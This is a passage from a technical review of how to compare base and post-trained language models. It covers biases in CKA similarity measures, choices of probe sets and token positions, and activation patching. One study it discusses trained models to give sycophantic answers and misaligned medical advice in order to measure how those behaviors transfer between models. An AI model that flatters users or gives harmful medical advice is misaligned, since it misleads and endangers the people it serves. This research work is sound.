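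When each row is the average over a text, the same dimension contributes 1,000 divided by the number of tokens, or 20 for a text of 50 tokens and 5 for one of 200. CKA then partly compares text lengths, which are the same for both models. Leaving out the first token removes most of the problem, though very large activations can also occur at other tokens, such as periods.

### Why unrelated data can score 0.80

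CKA is also biased when there are few inputs and many dimensions. Suppose both matrices contain independent standard Gaussian entries, so the two models are unrelated. The dot product of an input with itself is a sum of $p$ squares, so it is about $p$ in both models. Dot products between different inputs have random signs and a typical size of $\sqrt{p}$.

In the numerator of CKA, the random products mostly cancel, and the $n$ entries on the diagonal leave about $np^2$. In the denominator, all entries are squared and nothing cancels. The diagonal again gives $np^2$, and the roughly $n^2$ other entries add $n^2p$. Therefore

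$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n^2p} = \frac{p}{p+n}$$

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for two matrices of different widths, which reduces to almost the same expression when the widths are equal. For states with 4,096 dimensions, the scores for unrelated data are:

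| Number of inputs | CKA of unrelated data |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

All layers of a typical language model have the same width, so one might expect the bias to raise the whole depth profile equally. But real states don't spread evenly over their dimensions. What matters is the effective dimension $d = (\sum \lambda)^2 / \sum \lambda^2$, which equals $p$ if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. For Gaussian data, the score of unrelated states becomes $d/(d+n)$. If the true similarity is $s$, and both models have the same effective dimension, ordinary CKA is approximately

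$$s + (1 - s)\,\frac{d}{d+n}$$

The effective dimension can vary a lot between layers. In OLMo2-13B, for example, it drops sharply near the output. Suppose it falls from 500 to 100 while ordinary CKA falls from 0.98 to 0.94, a CKA drop about as large as the late one in OLMo2-32B. With 1,000 inputs, the true similarity falls from 0.97 to 0.93, so most of the drop is real. With 100 inputs, the true similarity is 0.88 at both depths, so the whole drop is an artifact.

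### The debiased version

The bias comes from the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. Debiased CKA therefore sets the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ to zero, giving $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$, and adjusts the centering to match. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, give the estimator as

$$H(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)} \left[ \text{tr}(\tilde{K}\tilde{L}) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde{K}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde{L}\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde{K}\tilde{L}\mathbf{1} \right]$$

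where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated data.

Murphy and colleagues used ordinary and debiased CKA to compare the internal states of image networks with brain recordings from people who viewed the same images. Ordinary CKA gave high scores even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. For magnetic recordings (MEG), it gave the same score whether or not they shuffled the images. Debiased CKA was about zero for random and shuffled data, and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI scans.

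Debiasing makes each $H$ an unbiased estimate, but their ratio is still not exactly unbiased, and it is noisy when there are few inputs. The correction also assumes that the inputs are independent, which tokens from the same text are not. It also doesn't stop strong directions from dominating CKA.

Shuffling is a useful control for base and tuned models too. Pairing each base state with the tuned state of a different input shows how much of the score is unrelated to the input. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that chance scores rise with effective dimension when a study reports the highest score among many pairs of layers. In the LLaMA-1 models, correcting for chance changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Comparing each layer only with its counterpart avoids this effect.

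A CKA score is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't name the estimator. Cloos and colleagues found 12 different versions of CKA in the code of five earlier studies. These gave widely varying scores for the same two datasets, and no simple conversion turned one version's scores into another's.

### Changing CKA without changing behavior

*Reliability of CKA as a similarity measure in deep learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2023) showed that CKA can change greatly while a network's behavior stays the same. According to Murphy and colleagues' summary of the work, CKA changes sharply when a subset of the states moves together, and a targeted manipulation can raise or lower the score at will without changing the network's behavior.

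A single outlying input can mislead CKA. Suppose 1,000 inputs have identical states in both models, spread evenly over 100 dimensions. If one input's state in the tuned model then moves in a direction outside those 100 dimensions, by 100 times the typical distance of a state from the average, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.02, although the other 999 states are unchanged. An outlier can also inflate CKA. If both models place the same input that far out, CKA is about 0.9999 even when the other 999 states are unrelated.

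Deliberate manipulations don't show how often ordinary post-training produces such cases. But very large activations occur naturally, so it makes sense to recompute CKA without the most extreme inputs and check whether the profile changes.

### How well CKA tracks behavior

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether similarity measures respond to changes that matter. They deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those that had the least variance. After each step, they trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models with different starting weights.

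CKA passed this threshold only after 97% of the directions were deleted, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance passed it at about 85% deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. The threshold is demanding for post-training research, since a base and a tuned model usually differ much less than two separately trained models. But the result shows that directions that barely affect CKA can contain a lot of usable information.

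PWCCA had the opposite weakness, rating the same layer in two separately trained models as more different than any two layers within one model. Ding and colleagues therefore also measured how well each index tracked differences in accuracy across many models. The table shows rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that larger differences in states always went with larger differences in accuracy.

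| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Starting weights and deleted directions | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Number test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

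The HANS row is closest to post-training. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT that differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. They do about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, ranges from zero to nearly 60%. CKA tracked these differences least well. In the last two rows, none of the measures was very useful.

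None of these tests compares a base model with its tuned version. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, describes a test that would suit this case, which checks whether differences in states correlate with differences in the models' predictions. Without such a check, it's hard to say whether a CKA of 0.94 reflects a large or small change. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning.

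### What other indices detect

Cosine similarity compares each state directly with its counterpart, so unlike CKA it responds to shifts and rotations. But a large average state can dominate it, whereas CKA subtracts the average. Suppose every state consists of a shared vector of length 10 plus an input-dependent part of length 1 at right angles to it. If training replaces the input-dependent parts with unrelated ones, cosine similarity is still 0.99, while debiased CKA falls to about zero. If training instead adds a constant vector the same length as the states and at right angles to them, cosine similarity falls to 0.71 and CKA stays at 1.

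Neighbor overlap is the share of each input's $k$ most similar other inputs that the two models have in common. It uses less information than CKA because it depends only on which inputs are nearest to each other, while CKA depends on all the distances between inputs, up to an overall scale. Shi and colleagues attribute many conflicting results to differences in the relations that each index compares.

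If post-training moves a cluster of harmful prompts much farther from the harmless ones, every prompt may keep its nearest neighbors, so neighbor overlap stays at 1 while CKA falls. If training only rearranges prompts within each cluster, neighbor overlap falls and CKA may hardly change. For a study of refusals, the wider gap between clusters could matter more than the rearrangement within them.

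Neighbor overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With $k$ fixed, adding inputs brings each input's nearest neighbors closer to it, so the overlap depends on finer distinctions and tends to fall. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, describes a hybrid called CKNNA, which computes CKA only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbors in both models.

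*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index that is less sensitive to outliers than CKA. This triplet index is the share of comparisons of the form "input A is closer to B than to C" that have the same answer in both models. It is 1 when the models arrange the inputs identically and about one half when the arrangements are unrelated, whatever the number of inputs or dimensions. The paper proves a limit on how much a few inputs can change the index, which is 0.003 for one outlier among 1,000 inputs and about 0.06 for 20.

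| Index | Constant shift | Rotation of all states | One extreme input | Score for unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Detects | Detects | Small effect on the average | Depends on the average states |
| Ordinary CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Can dominate | $d/(d+n)$ for Gaussian data |
| Debiased CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Can dominate | About 0 |
| Procrustes distance | Ignores | Ignores | Can dominate | Depends on $n$ and $p$ |
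| Neighbor overlap | Ignores | Ignores | Small effect | About $k/(n-1)$ |
| Triplet index | Ignores | Ignores | Small effect | About 0.5 |

The last two rows assume straight-line distances. With cosine distance, a constant shift does affect them. Cosine similarity and debiased CKA together detect shifts, rotations and changes in how the inputs are arranged, with little extra computation.

### Small cosine changes in Gemma 3 1B

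*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* used cosine similarity to support its claim that raw states barely move. It fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on MultiNLI, mathematics, tool use and refusals of harmful requests. It started from Google's instruction-tuned version, so the results show the effect of further training on an already tuned model. After refusal training, cosine similarity was 0.998 at layer 7, 0.996 at layer 13 and 0.980 at layer 22 of 26.

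The differences are larger than these values suggest. Two vectors of equal length differ by 20% of their length when their cosine is 0.98, and by 28% when it is 0.96, the lowest value in the study. The sparse autoencoder's features changed more, with similarities of 0.898, 0.883 and 0.707 at the three layers after refusal training.

To find the features behind the change, the study then extracted the main directions in which the states had moved, pushed the original model's states a short way along each one, and recorded which features switched on or off. Some of these features had no obvious connection to the task. After training on MultiNLI, which contains no programming, 40% of the listed features at layer 22 concerned code.

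For refusal training, the study lists 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. Every other task had at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7, so the study concludes that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly. The evidence for this is thin. The study kept ten features for each direction it flagged as unusual, so the counts only mean that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Feature similarity fell most at layer 22, as in the other tasks. The study also subtracted the average change before extracting directions, so a constant shift could not appear among them.

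### The same models on web text and on instructions

The choice of probe texts can determine whether a similarity measure detects a change in the later layers. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B by neighbor overlap, using the state at each text's last token and its ten nearest neighbors. Corresponding layers were similar at every depth on web texts, but the later layers were much less similar on the instructions in IFEval.

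Both tests used the same weights, so the difference must come from the inputs. Both models probably continue a news article in much the same way, but when given an instruction, the tuned model answers it, while the base model may continue writing the prompt. The size of the probe set probably doesn't explain the difference, because IFEval has only about 500 prompts, compared with 2,048 web texts, and a smaller set tends to raise neighbor overlap.

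Wolfram and Schein suggest that later layers may handle the functions that instruction tuning targets, or that the developers may have trained only those layers. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's would test the second explanation directly. Similarity alone is weak evidence for the first, because the differences in late layers may have begun in earlier ones.

Inputs far from ordinary text can produce another profile. When Wolfram and Schein gave independently trained models strings of random characters, the early and late layers were similar across models, but the middle layers were not. The early and late layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters. Two models can therefore score as similar because both respond to a superficial property of the probe set.

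Mixing many kinds of prompt into one probe set can hide a change that affects only a few of them. Suppose 2% of the inputs are harmful requests, and post-training replaces their states with unrelated ones of similar size while leaving the rest unchanged. Debiased CKA would be about $0.98^2 = 0.96$, which a researcher could easily dismiss as a minor difference. Computing CKA separately for harmful requests and for harmless requests of similar length and style would reveal the change.

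Results from one probe set may not hold on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured whether pairs of models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on others. This consistency depended mainly on the models' training objective, and less on their architecture or size. Since post-training changes the objective, a similarity profile from web text poorly predicts one from conversations.

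### Token positions and chat templates

Researchers must also choose whether each row of the matrix represents a single token, the last token of a text, or an average over the whole text. Averaging can hide a local change. For example, if post-training affects only the last position of a 50-token prompt, averaging divides the difference by 50.

*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) used CKA to compare DeepSeek-V3's representations of English texts and their Italian translations. It tested three ways to represent a text: the last token, the average of the last 20 tokens, and those 20 states joined into one long vector. CKA peaked in the central layers with all three, but its values in other layers depended more on which was used. With the last token alone, CKA was only 0.059 at the final layer. With the joined vectors, it was very high in the first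 layers, where two other measures showed little similarity. Joining 20 states multiplies the number of dimensions by 20, so the width bias may explain those high values.

Chat templates, which surround the user's text with fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is, raise a similar problem. If a researcher gives the tuned model the template and the base model plain text, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of different inputs. Giving both models exactly the same tokens avoids this, but neither format is neutral. The tuned model may not behave as it does in a chat if it gets plain text, because post-training taught it to use the template. The template may also mean little to the base model, since its tokens may have been rare in that model's training data.

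The template also changes the last token from the end of the user's request to, usually, part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The tuned model is about to begin its answer there, so a difference between the models in the late layers could be larger at that token than at the end of the request.

Template tokens before the user's text have the same states in every conversation, so if each token is a row, the matrices contain many identical rows. These can raise CKA even in its debiased form, which removes only each row's comparison with itself. Researchers can leave these tokens out of the matrices while still giving them to both models.

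## What does patching between a base and a tuned model establish?

CKA and similar indices can show that two models' states differ, but not whether the difference affects behavior. Cross-model activation patching tests this by copying states from one model into the other and scoring the output. The conclusion a successful patch supports depends on which states the researcher copies, at which token positions, and from which model.

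### The procedure

Patching copies states from the source model into the receiving model at a chosen site while the receiving model processes the same input. Every later step uses the receiving model's own weights.

Patching can replace the whole residual state after a layer, the output of a single attention head or MLP, or only a few directions within a state. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched the 16 directions in which a fine-tuned model's states at layer 18 differed most from the base model's. This gave the base model 91% to 94% of the tuned model's performance.

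A recovery score measures how much of the gap between the base and tuned models a patch closes, which differs from the share of the tuned model's accuracy that the patched model reaches. The base model had 36.3% accuracy, and patching a low-dimensional difference raised this to 73.0%. If that is 91% to 94% of the tuned model's accuracy, the patch closed 84% to 89% of the gap. The recovery score is unstable when the gap is small, because a random shift of 0.01 closes half of a gap of 0.02. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how models infer a conversation partner's expertise, discards all comparisons with a gap below 0.05, about a fifth of the total.

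Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) made early use of patching across models in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, to study why training on arithmetic made Llama-7B better at an unrelated task. In this task, the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then names the contents of one. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82%.

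Prakash and colleagues identified 72 attention heads that reproduce Llama-7B's full accuracy on their own. In the tuned models, the same heads alone reached 72% and 73% accuracy, so most of the mechanism had survived fine-tuning. They then copied the outputs of groups of heads from the tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the tuned models' full level, and copying the heads that pass on the object's position produced part of that gain.

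This doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the fetching heads themselves. A head's output depends on its inputs, and these heads come last in the chain, so their outputs include any improvement made earlier. Testing whether their own weights matter requires weight patching.

### Enough for the behavior, or needed for it

Moving tuned states into the base model tests whether those states are enough to produce the behavior. Moving base states into the tuned model tests whether the behavior needs the tuned states. The answers can differ. Suppose post-training changed the outputs of two heads, A and B, and a researcher patches only A:

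| What produces the behavior | Tuned A into base model | Base A into tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Behavior appears | Behavior disappears |
| Either A or B | Behavior appears | Behavior remains |
| A and B together | Nothing happens | Behavior disappears |

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) runs every patch in both directions and reports the mean recovery. The mean doesn't show whether a mechanism has a backup or needs both of its parts. In the table, "either A or B" would score 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, and "A and B together" would score the reverse, so both would average 0.5.

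### Why a whole-state patch must succeed at the last layer

Suppose a researcher copies the tuned model's whole residual state, at all positions, into the base model after layer $l$. Let $R(l)$ be the recovery score, $h'_L$ the tuned model's state after the last layer $L$, and $O$ and $O'$ the final normalization and output matrix of the base and tuned models. After the last layer, no blocks remain to process the patched state, so

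$$\text{patched output} = O(h'_L), \qquad \text{tuned output} = O'(h'_L)$$

If post-training left the final normalization and output matrix unchanged, these are identical and $R(L)$ is exactly 1. If it changed them slightly, $R(L)$ should be close to 1. This holds for any behavior and wherever in the network the change took place. At the other end, patching the token embeddings before layer 1 gives an $R(0)$ near 0, provided post-training barely changed the embeddings. The rises between layers therefore add up to about 1:

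$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big[R(l) - R(l-1)\big] = R(L) - R(0) \approx 1$$

Patching the whole state after layer $l$ is equivalent to running the tuned model's first $l$ layers followed by the base model's remaining layers. The hybrid models that produce $R(l-1)$ and $R(l)$ therefore differ only in layer $l$. The rise from $R(l-1)$ to $R(l)$ is the effect of giving that layer its tuned weights when the layers below it are tuned and the layers above it are not.

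The height of the curve at a given layer shows how much of the behavior the base model's remaining layers can produce from the state at that depth, regardless of which layer put the information there. In the ten-layer "French" example, $R$ is 0 after layer 1 and 1 from layer 2 on. Layers 2 through 10 tie for the highest score, but $R$ rises only at layer 2, where post-training changed the weights.

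Real curves can fall where a tuned layer produces output that the base model's later layers process incorrectly, and they can go above 1 or below 0. But a whole-state curve should still end near 1, so the last layer is a useful check on the experiment. Laubrock applied this check to hybrids of base and SFT models, using $d'$, a measure of how well a model's answers separate two classes (0 is chance). At the two ends of the network, $d'$ was within 0.05 of the expected model's value in 15 of 16 cases, and the largest difference was 0.12.

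Other researchers treat successful patching at the end of the network as uninformative. *Encoded Early, Used Late* patches the layer it measures as a control, which should score near 1 whatever the patch contains. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) excludes the final block because patching the answer token there is close to reading out the source run's scores.

The positions that the check requires patching depend on the outcome being measured. If the outcome is a single next token, the last position is enough, because the output matrix computes that token's logits from that state alone. If the outcome is the probability of a whole response, the patch has to cover the last prompt token and every response token except the last, because the model predicts each response token from the state at the position before it. The check doesn't apply to patches of a single component, such as the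 last MLP's output, which is only one term in the final sum, so its recovery score could take any value.

### A mid-layer peak in Llama-3.2-1B

*Alignment is Localized*, published in October 2025, patches states from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, into the base model. It uses 80 prompts, each with one response that human raters chose and one that they rejected. The score is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Patching raised this score most in the middle layers and had little effect in the early and late ones. If whole states were patched, the effect should not be so small in the late layers.

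Let $G$ be the difference between the tuned and base models' scores without patching. If the patch replaced the whole state at every position that the score depends on, its effect after layer 16 would have to be about $G$. A small effect after layer 16 therefore means that either $G$ is small or the patch replaced only part of that state. The paper reports changes in the score but not $G$. If $G$ is close to zero, the mid-layer hybrids preferred the chosen responses more strongly than either real model does, and the peak would not show where the tuned model acquires its preferences.

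The paper also doesn't specify which token positions it patched. Several choices would produce little late effect:

| Patched states | Why late patches do little |
|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | Response tokens have few layers left in which to read them, and after layer 16 only the first response token can change |
| Last prompt token only | The same, with even less information to read |
| Output of one attention or MLP block | A late block adds only one of 32 block outputs to the final state |

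Patching only prompt tokens could easily create a mid-layer peak. In the early layers, the two models' states have not yet diverged much, and by the late layers, attention has already carried the relevant information from the prompt to the response tokens. Patching only the last token of each response cannot explain the curve, because no scored prediction depends on that token's state at any layer.

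A similar peak appears in the same base model without fine-tuning. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) copied states at three token positions from one prompt to another within Llama-3.2-1B, at each layer from 7 to the last. For one type of question, the effect was largest at layer 9 and then declined steadily. A mid-layer peak in this model can therefore reflect the layers at which information moves from the patched positions to later tokens.

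*Alignment is Localized* includes several controls. Patching the base model's own states back into it changed almost nothing, which suggests that the patching code does not produce the effect. Patching in Gaussian noise also barely changed the score, so the effect seems to depend on what the tuned states contain. The noise result is surprising, because replacing every state with noise should ruin the model's predictions. It would be easier to understand if the patch covered only a few positions. In mixtures of base and tuned states, the effect grew with the tuned share, but most real effects would do so whatever their location.

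Moving base states into the tuned model changed little, from which the paper concludes that alignment information flows in one direction. But the last-layer check applies here too, since a full patch after layer 16 should turn the tuned model's score into the base model's, a change of about $-G$. A minimal change at every layer again suggests that the gap is small or the patch is partial.

The size of the effect is another problem. In a follow-up at layer 9, a reconstruction of the tuned states from four directions gave a mean of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states. If these are changes in natural-log units, the patch multiplied the odds in favor of the chosen response by about $10^{69}$. Summing log-probabilities over long responses can produce numbers this large. If a patch lowered every token's log-probability by one unit, and the rejected response were 160 tokens longer than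 the chosen one, the score would rise by 160 without any change in preference. The paper doesn't mention correcting for length.

Its second line of evidence is a LASSO regression, which predicts an outcome from many variables and sets the coefficients of unneeded variables to zero. The regression predicted the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, so prompts with a larger difference at that layer had a slightly smaller patching effect. This does not fit the simple account that the difference at layer 8 produces the preference. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated variables and drop the others, and distances at neighboring layers usually correlate strongly, so the zeros at layers 7 and 9 are weak evidence that those layers don't matter.

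Finally, it is unclear what kind of training the result concerns. The paper's discussion is about preference optimization, and the caption of its main figure labels the tuned model "DPO" (direct preference optimization), but its methods section says that SFT produced the tuned model. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one in the title. In one small model, patching in some set of mid-layer tuned states moved the base model's score more than patching in the corresponding early or late states did. Reporting $G$, the patched positions and the result at layer 16 would clarify how to interpret the peak.

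### The change moves between token positions

Laubrock's November 2026 study specifies the positions it patched, and its results show how much they matter. It patched states between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, which both have 32 layers. The prompt presented a text and then asked whether a human or an AI had written it. For textbook summaries, SFT made the answers worse, lowering $d'$ from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2. A negative value means the model ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

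At layer 16, replacing the Apertus base model's states for the text with the SFT model's left $d'$ at 0.43, while replacing its states for the question after the text lowered $d'$ to −0.42. In a sweep over 12 layers, the states after the text carried the difference between the base and SFT models from layer 12 onward in OLMo 2 and from layer 14 onward in Apertus.

Below that depth, OLMo 2's text states never transferred the difference, but the instruction before the text carried 34% to 48% of it at layers 6 to 10. In Apertus, the SFT model's text states carried 22% to 46% at layers 2 to 12. Patching only the text states would have shown an early effect in Apertus and none in OLMo 2.

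In a second task, the change moves from one part of the prompt to another. The models judged whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. SFT raised OLMo 2's $d'$ from 0.34 to 3.09 on the 100 pairs of statements used for patching. The table gives the share of this improvement that the SFT model's states transferred to the base model.

| Layer | Statement tokens | Tokens after the statement |
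|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

From layer 20 on, patching the statement tokens transferred nothing. By then the information had passed to the tokens after the statement, where the whole improvement was available by layer 16. A researcher who patched only the statement tokens would have found a sharp peak at layer 12 and might have wrongly concluded that the later layers play no part. The shares at layers 12 to 16 add up to more than 100%, so they aren't separate portions of the effect.

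The pattern differed in other models. In Apertus, patching the tokens after the statement transferred 96% of the improvement as early as layer 10, while patching the statement tokens never transferred more than 23%. In Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, patching the instruction and question before the statement transferred 90% at layer 16. Laubrock also points out that the activations at the tokens after the statement include information accumulated in lower layers. Patching them shows where the difference is at a given depth, but not which computation produced it.

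### Prompt processing and generation

A tuned model could behave differently from its base model because it processes the prompt differently or because it generates the answer differently. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separates these possibilities. For each token, attention computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which contains the information passed to them. Models store both in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through these keys and values.

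The study, from October 2026, used LoRA to train 12 behaviors into each of three models. "Base" here means the instruction-tuned model before the LoRA training. The researchers copied the cache from the tuned model into the base model and the other way round. They replaced the cache for all prompt tokens except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the generated answer.

Conventions such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests generally transferred when the base model received the tuned model's cache for the prompt and generated the answer with its own weights. Dispositions such as sycophancy and harmful medical advice also transferred to a substantial degree, though some needed the cache for the generated tokens as well. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model gave none. With the tuned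 model's full cache, the base model gave them 4.8% of the time, a recovery score of about 0.67.

Capabilities such as extracting data into a structured format and converting requests into formal commands mostly did not transfer. The ability to turn Georgian or Hungarian spelling into pronunciation transferred in part. To perform such tasks, the model generally needed its tuned weights while it generated the answer.

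The reverse patch gave mostly consistent results. Giving the tuned model the base model's cache removed most conventions and dispositions, while capabilities usually survived. One exception was step-by-step reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, where either the tuned cache or the tuned weights were enough to produce it. Loos and Eberle found that conventions shifted toward this redundant pattern when they used higher learning rates or trained all the weights. In the formal-command task, patching the generated tokens' cache also made 17% to 41% of the tuned models' answers collapse into repetition.

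Extending the patch one token at a time showed that a few positions accounted for most of the effect, especially the system prompt and the chat template. For dispositions, the last token of the prompt was particularly important. These tokens were the same in every training example, which may have taught the model to store the behavior there. Since the cache includes every layer, the experiment can show which tokens and stages of processing carry a behavior, but not which layers. It does show that "late" can mean late in the network or late in the text, and that a patch can test one without testing the other.

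### States that neither model would produce

A patched run can contain combinations of states that never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disk of radius $r$, with one state at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Copying the second coordinate of the second state into the first state gives $(r, r)$. Both coordinates have values that occur in natural states, but the point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, which is outside the disk.

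Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods can put a model into internal states it doesn't normally reach. These states can be harmless if their unusual part doesn't affect later layers. They can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and this pathway may produce the behavior the researcher expected. The patch would then seem to confirm a mechanism that plays no role in the unpatched model.

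Copying the whole state at every position avoids mixing coordinates from the two models, since the source model produces that state itself. But the receiving model's later layers may never have processed such a state. Patching only some positions also creates a mismatch between positions, for instance between tuned states for a question and base states for the text it refers to.

Laubrock's results include a likely example. Replacing the Apertus base model's layer-12 states after the text with the SFT model's lowered $d'$ to −0.48, far below the SFT model's own −0.04. The recovery score is about 1.9, so the patch did more than transfer the SFT model's behavior. On a factual task that SFT had barely affected, hybrids of the two models stayed within 0.08 of the original models' range, so mixing the models evidently doesn't break them in general. However, the authorship answers were close to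 chance, where small disturbances can more easily reorder the texts.

The main reply to this objection is that base and tuned models are closely related. Prakash and colleagues note that Llama-7B could use the tuned heads' outputs even though fine-tuning might have encoded the information differently. Success on a demanding task is some evidence of compatibility, because an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to make a model name the right object. It is weaker evidence when the outcome is a simple tendency, such as refusing, that a disturbance could trigger by accident. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training their intervention to keep patched states close to natural ones, without losing accuracy in a 7B model. Their solution suits methods that learn which part of a state to swap, so it doesn't apply directly to copying whole states.

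### Later layers can undo a patch or depend on several

A patch may have no effect because later layers restore what it changed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) replaced the final token's state with one from a prompt that leads to a different answer. Replacing it after a single block had almost no effect, but replacing it after every remaining block made the model choose the new answer on all 64 test prompts. Presumably, after a single patch, later layers read the old information again from the unpatched tokens.

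The repeated patch includes the last block, and the last-layer check showed that this replacement alone determines the next token, so the perfect score is less informative than it looks. The single patch's failure is more useful because it shows that information at one position can matter even when patching there has a weak effect.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, measured how incomplete a one-position patch can be by running Qwen3-32B on a question and on a reworded version of it. They copied only the last token's state at layer 52 from one run to the other. At layer 54, the resulting change differed from the difference between the unpatched runs by an average of 48% of that difference's size.

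Patching all positions at once gives the later layers only the source model's states. If the behavior still fails to appear, the receiving model's later layers cannot produce it from those states, possibly because the behavior requires changes in the later layers too.

Effects can also depend on combinations of layers. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, copied the state at the end of an instruction into a run of the same OLMo 2 model that lacked the instruction. For a task about whether animals can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 together helped much more than the sum of their separate effects, so testing one layer at a time would have underestimated both.

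The evidence has two weaknesses. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested for this pattern in the ten pairs of layers with the largest combined effects, which made them more likely to find it. Their main score, the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, can also create the pattern by itself. If each patch alone moves the answer from rank 100 to rank 10, each adds 0.09 to the score. If both together move it to rank 1, they add 0.99, more than five times the sum. However, Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in the answer's raw score, which doesn't have this problem.

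Patching whole states in both directions between a base and a tuned model partly tests whether the effect of a layer's tuned weights depends on the other layers. Patching tuned states into the base model measures the effect of layer $l$'s tuned weights with tuned layers below and base layers above. Patching base states into the tuned model measures it with base layers below and tuned layers above. If the two estimates disagree, the effect depends on the other layers, and no single number can describe the layer's contribution.

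### Patches of equal size

Because differences accumulate with depth, copying a late state usually changes the receiving model more than copying an early one. A larger effect may then come from a larger push. Hu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by making the push equally long at every layer. Let $c_l$ be the source state minus the receiving state after layer $l$, $D_l$ its length, and $D_{\min}$ the smallest such length among the layers tested. Instead of replacing the state, they added

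$$v_l = 0.5\, D_{\min}\, \frac{c_l}{D_l}$$

This keeps the direction of the difference at each layer but uses a fixed distance. Hu and colleagues tested it on 72 cases in which rewording a question had made Qwen3-32B answer it wrongly. At the final prompt token, they moved the model's hidden state toward its state under the original wording and measured the change in the right answer's margin over its strongest competitor.

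| Layer (of 64) | Gain for the right answer |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.023 |
| 48 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 0.155 |
| 52 | 0.269 |
| 54 | 0.465 |
| 56 | 0.417 |

The effect peaked at layer 54 and was slightly lower at layer 56, so it did not simply increase toward the output. Larger patches cannot explain its growth from layer 40 to layer 54. The direction of a patch evidently mattered far more than its size. In a separate test at layer 54, moving halfway to the original state improved the right answer's lead by 2.153, while moving the same distance in random directions improved it by only 0.013.

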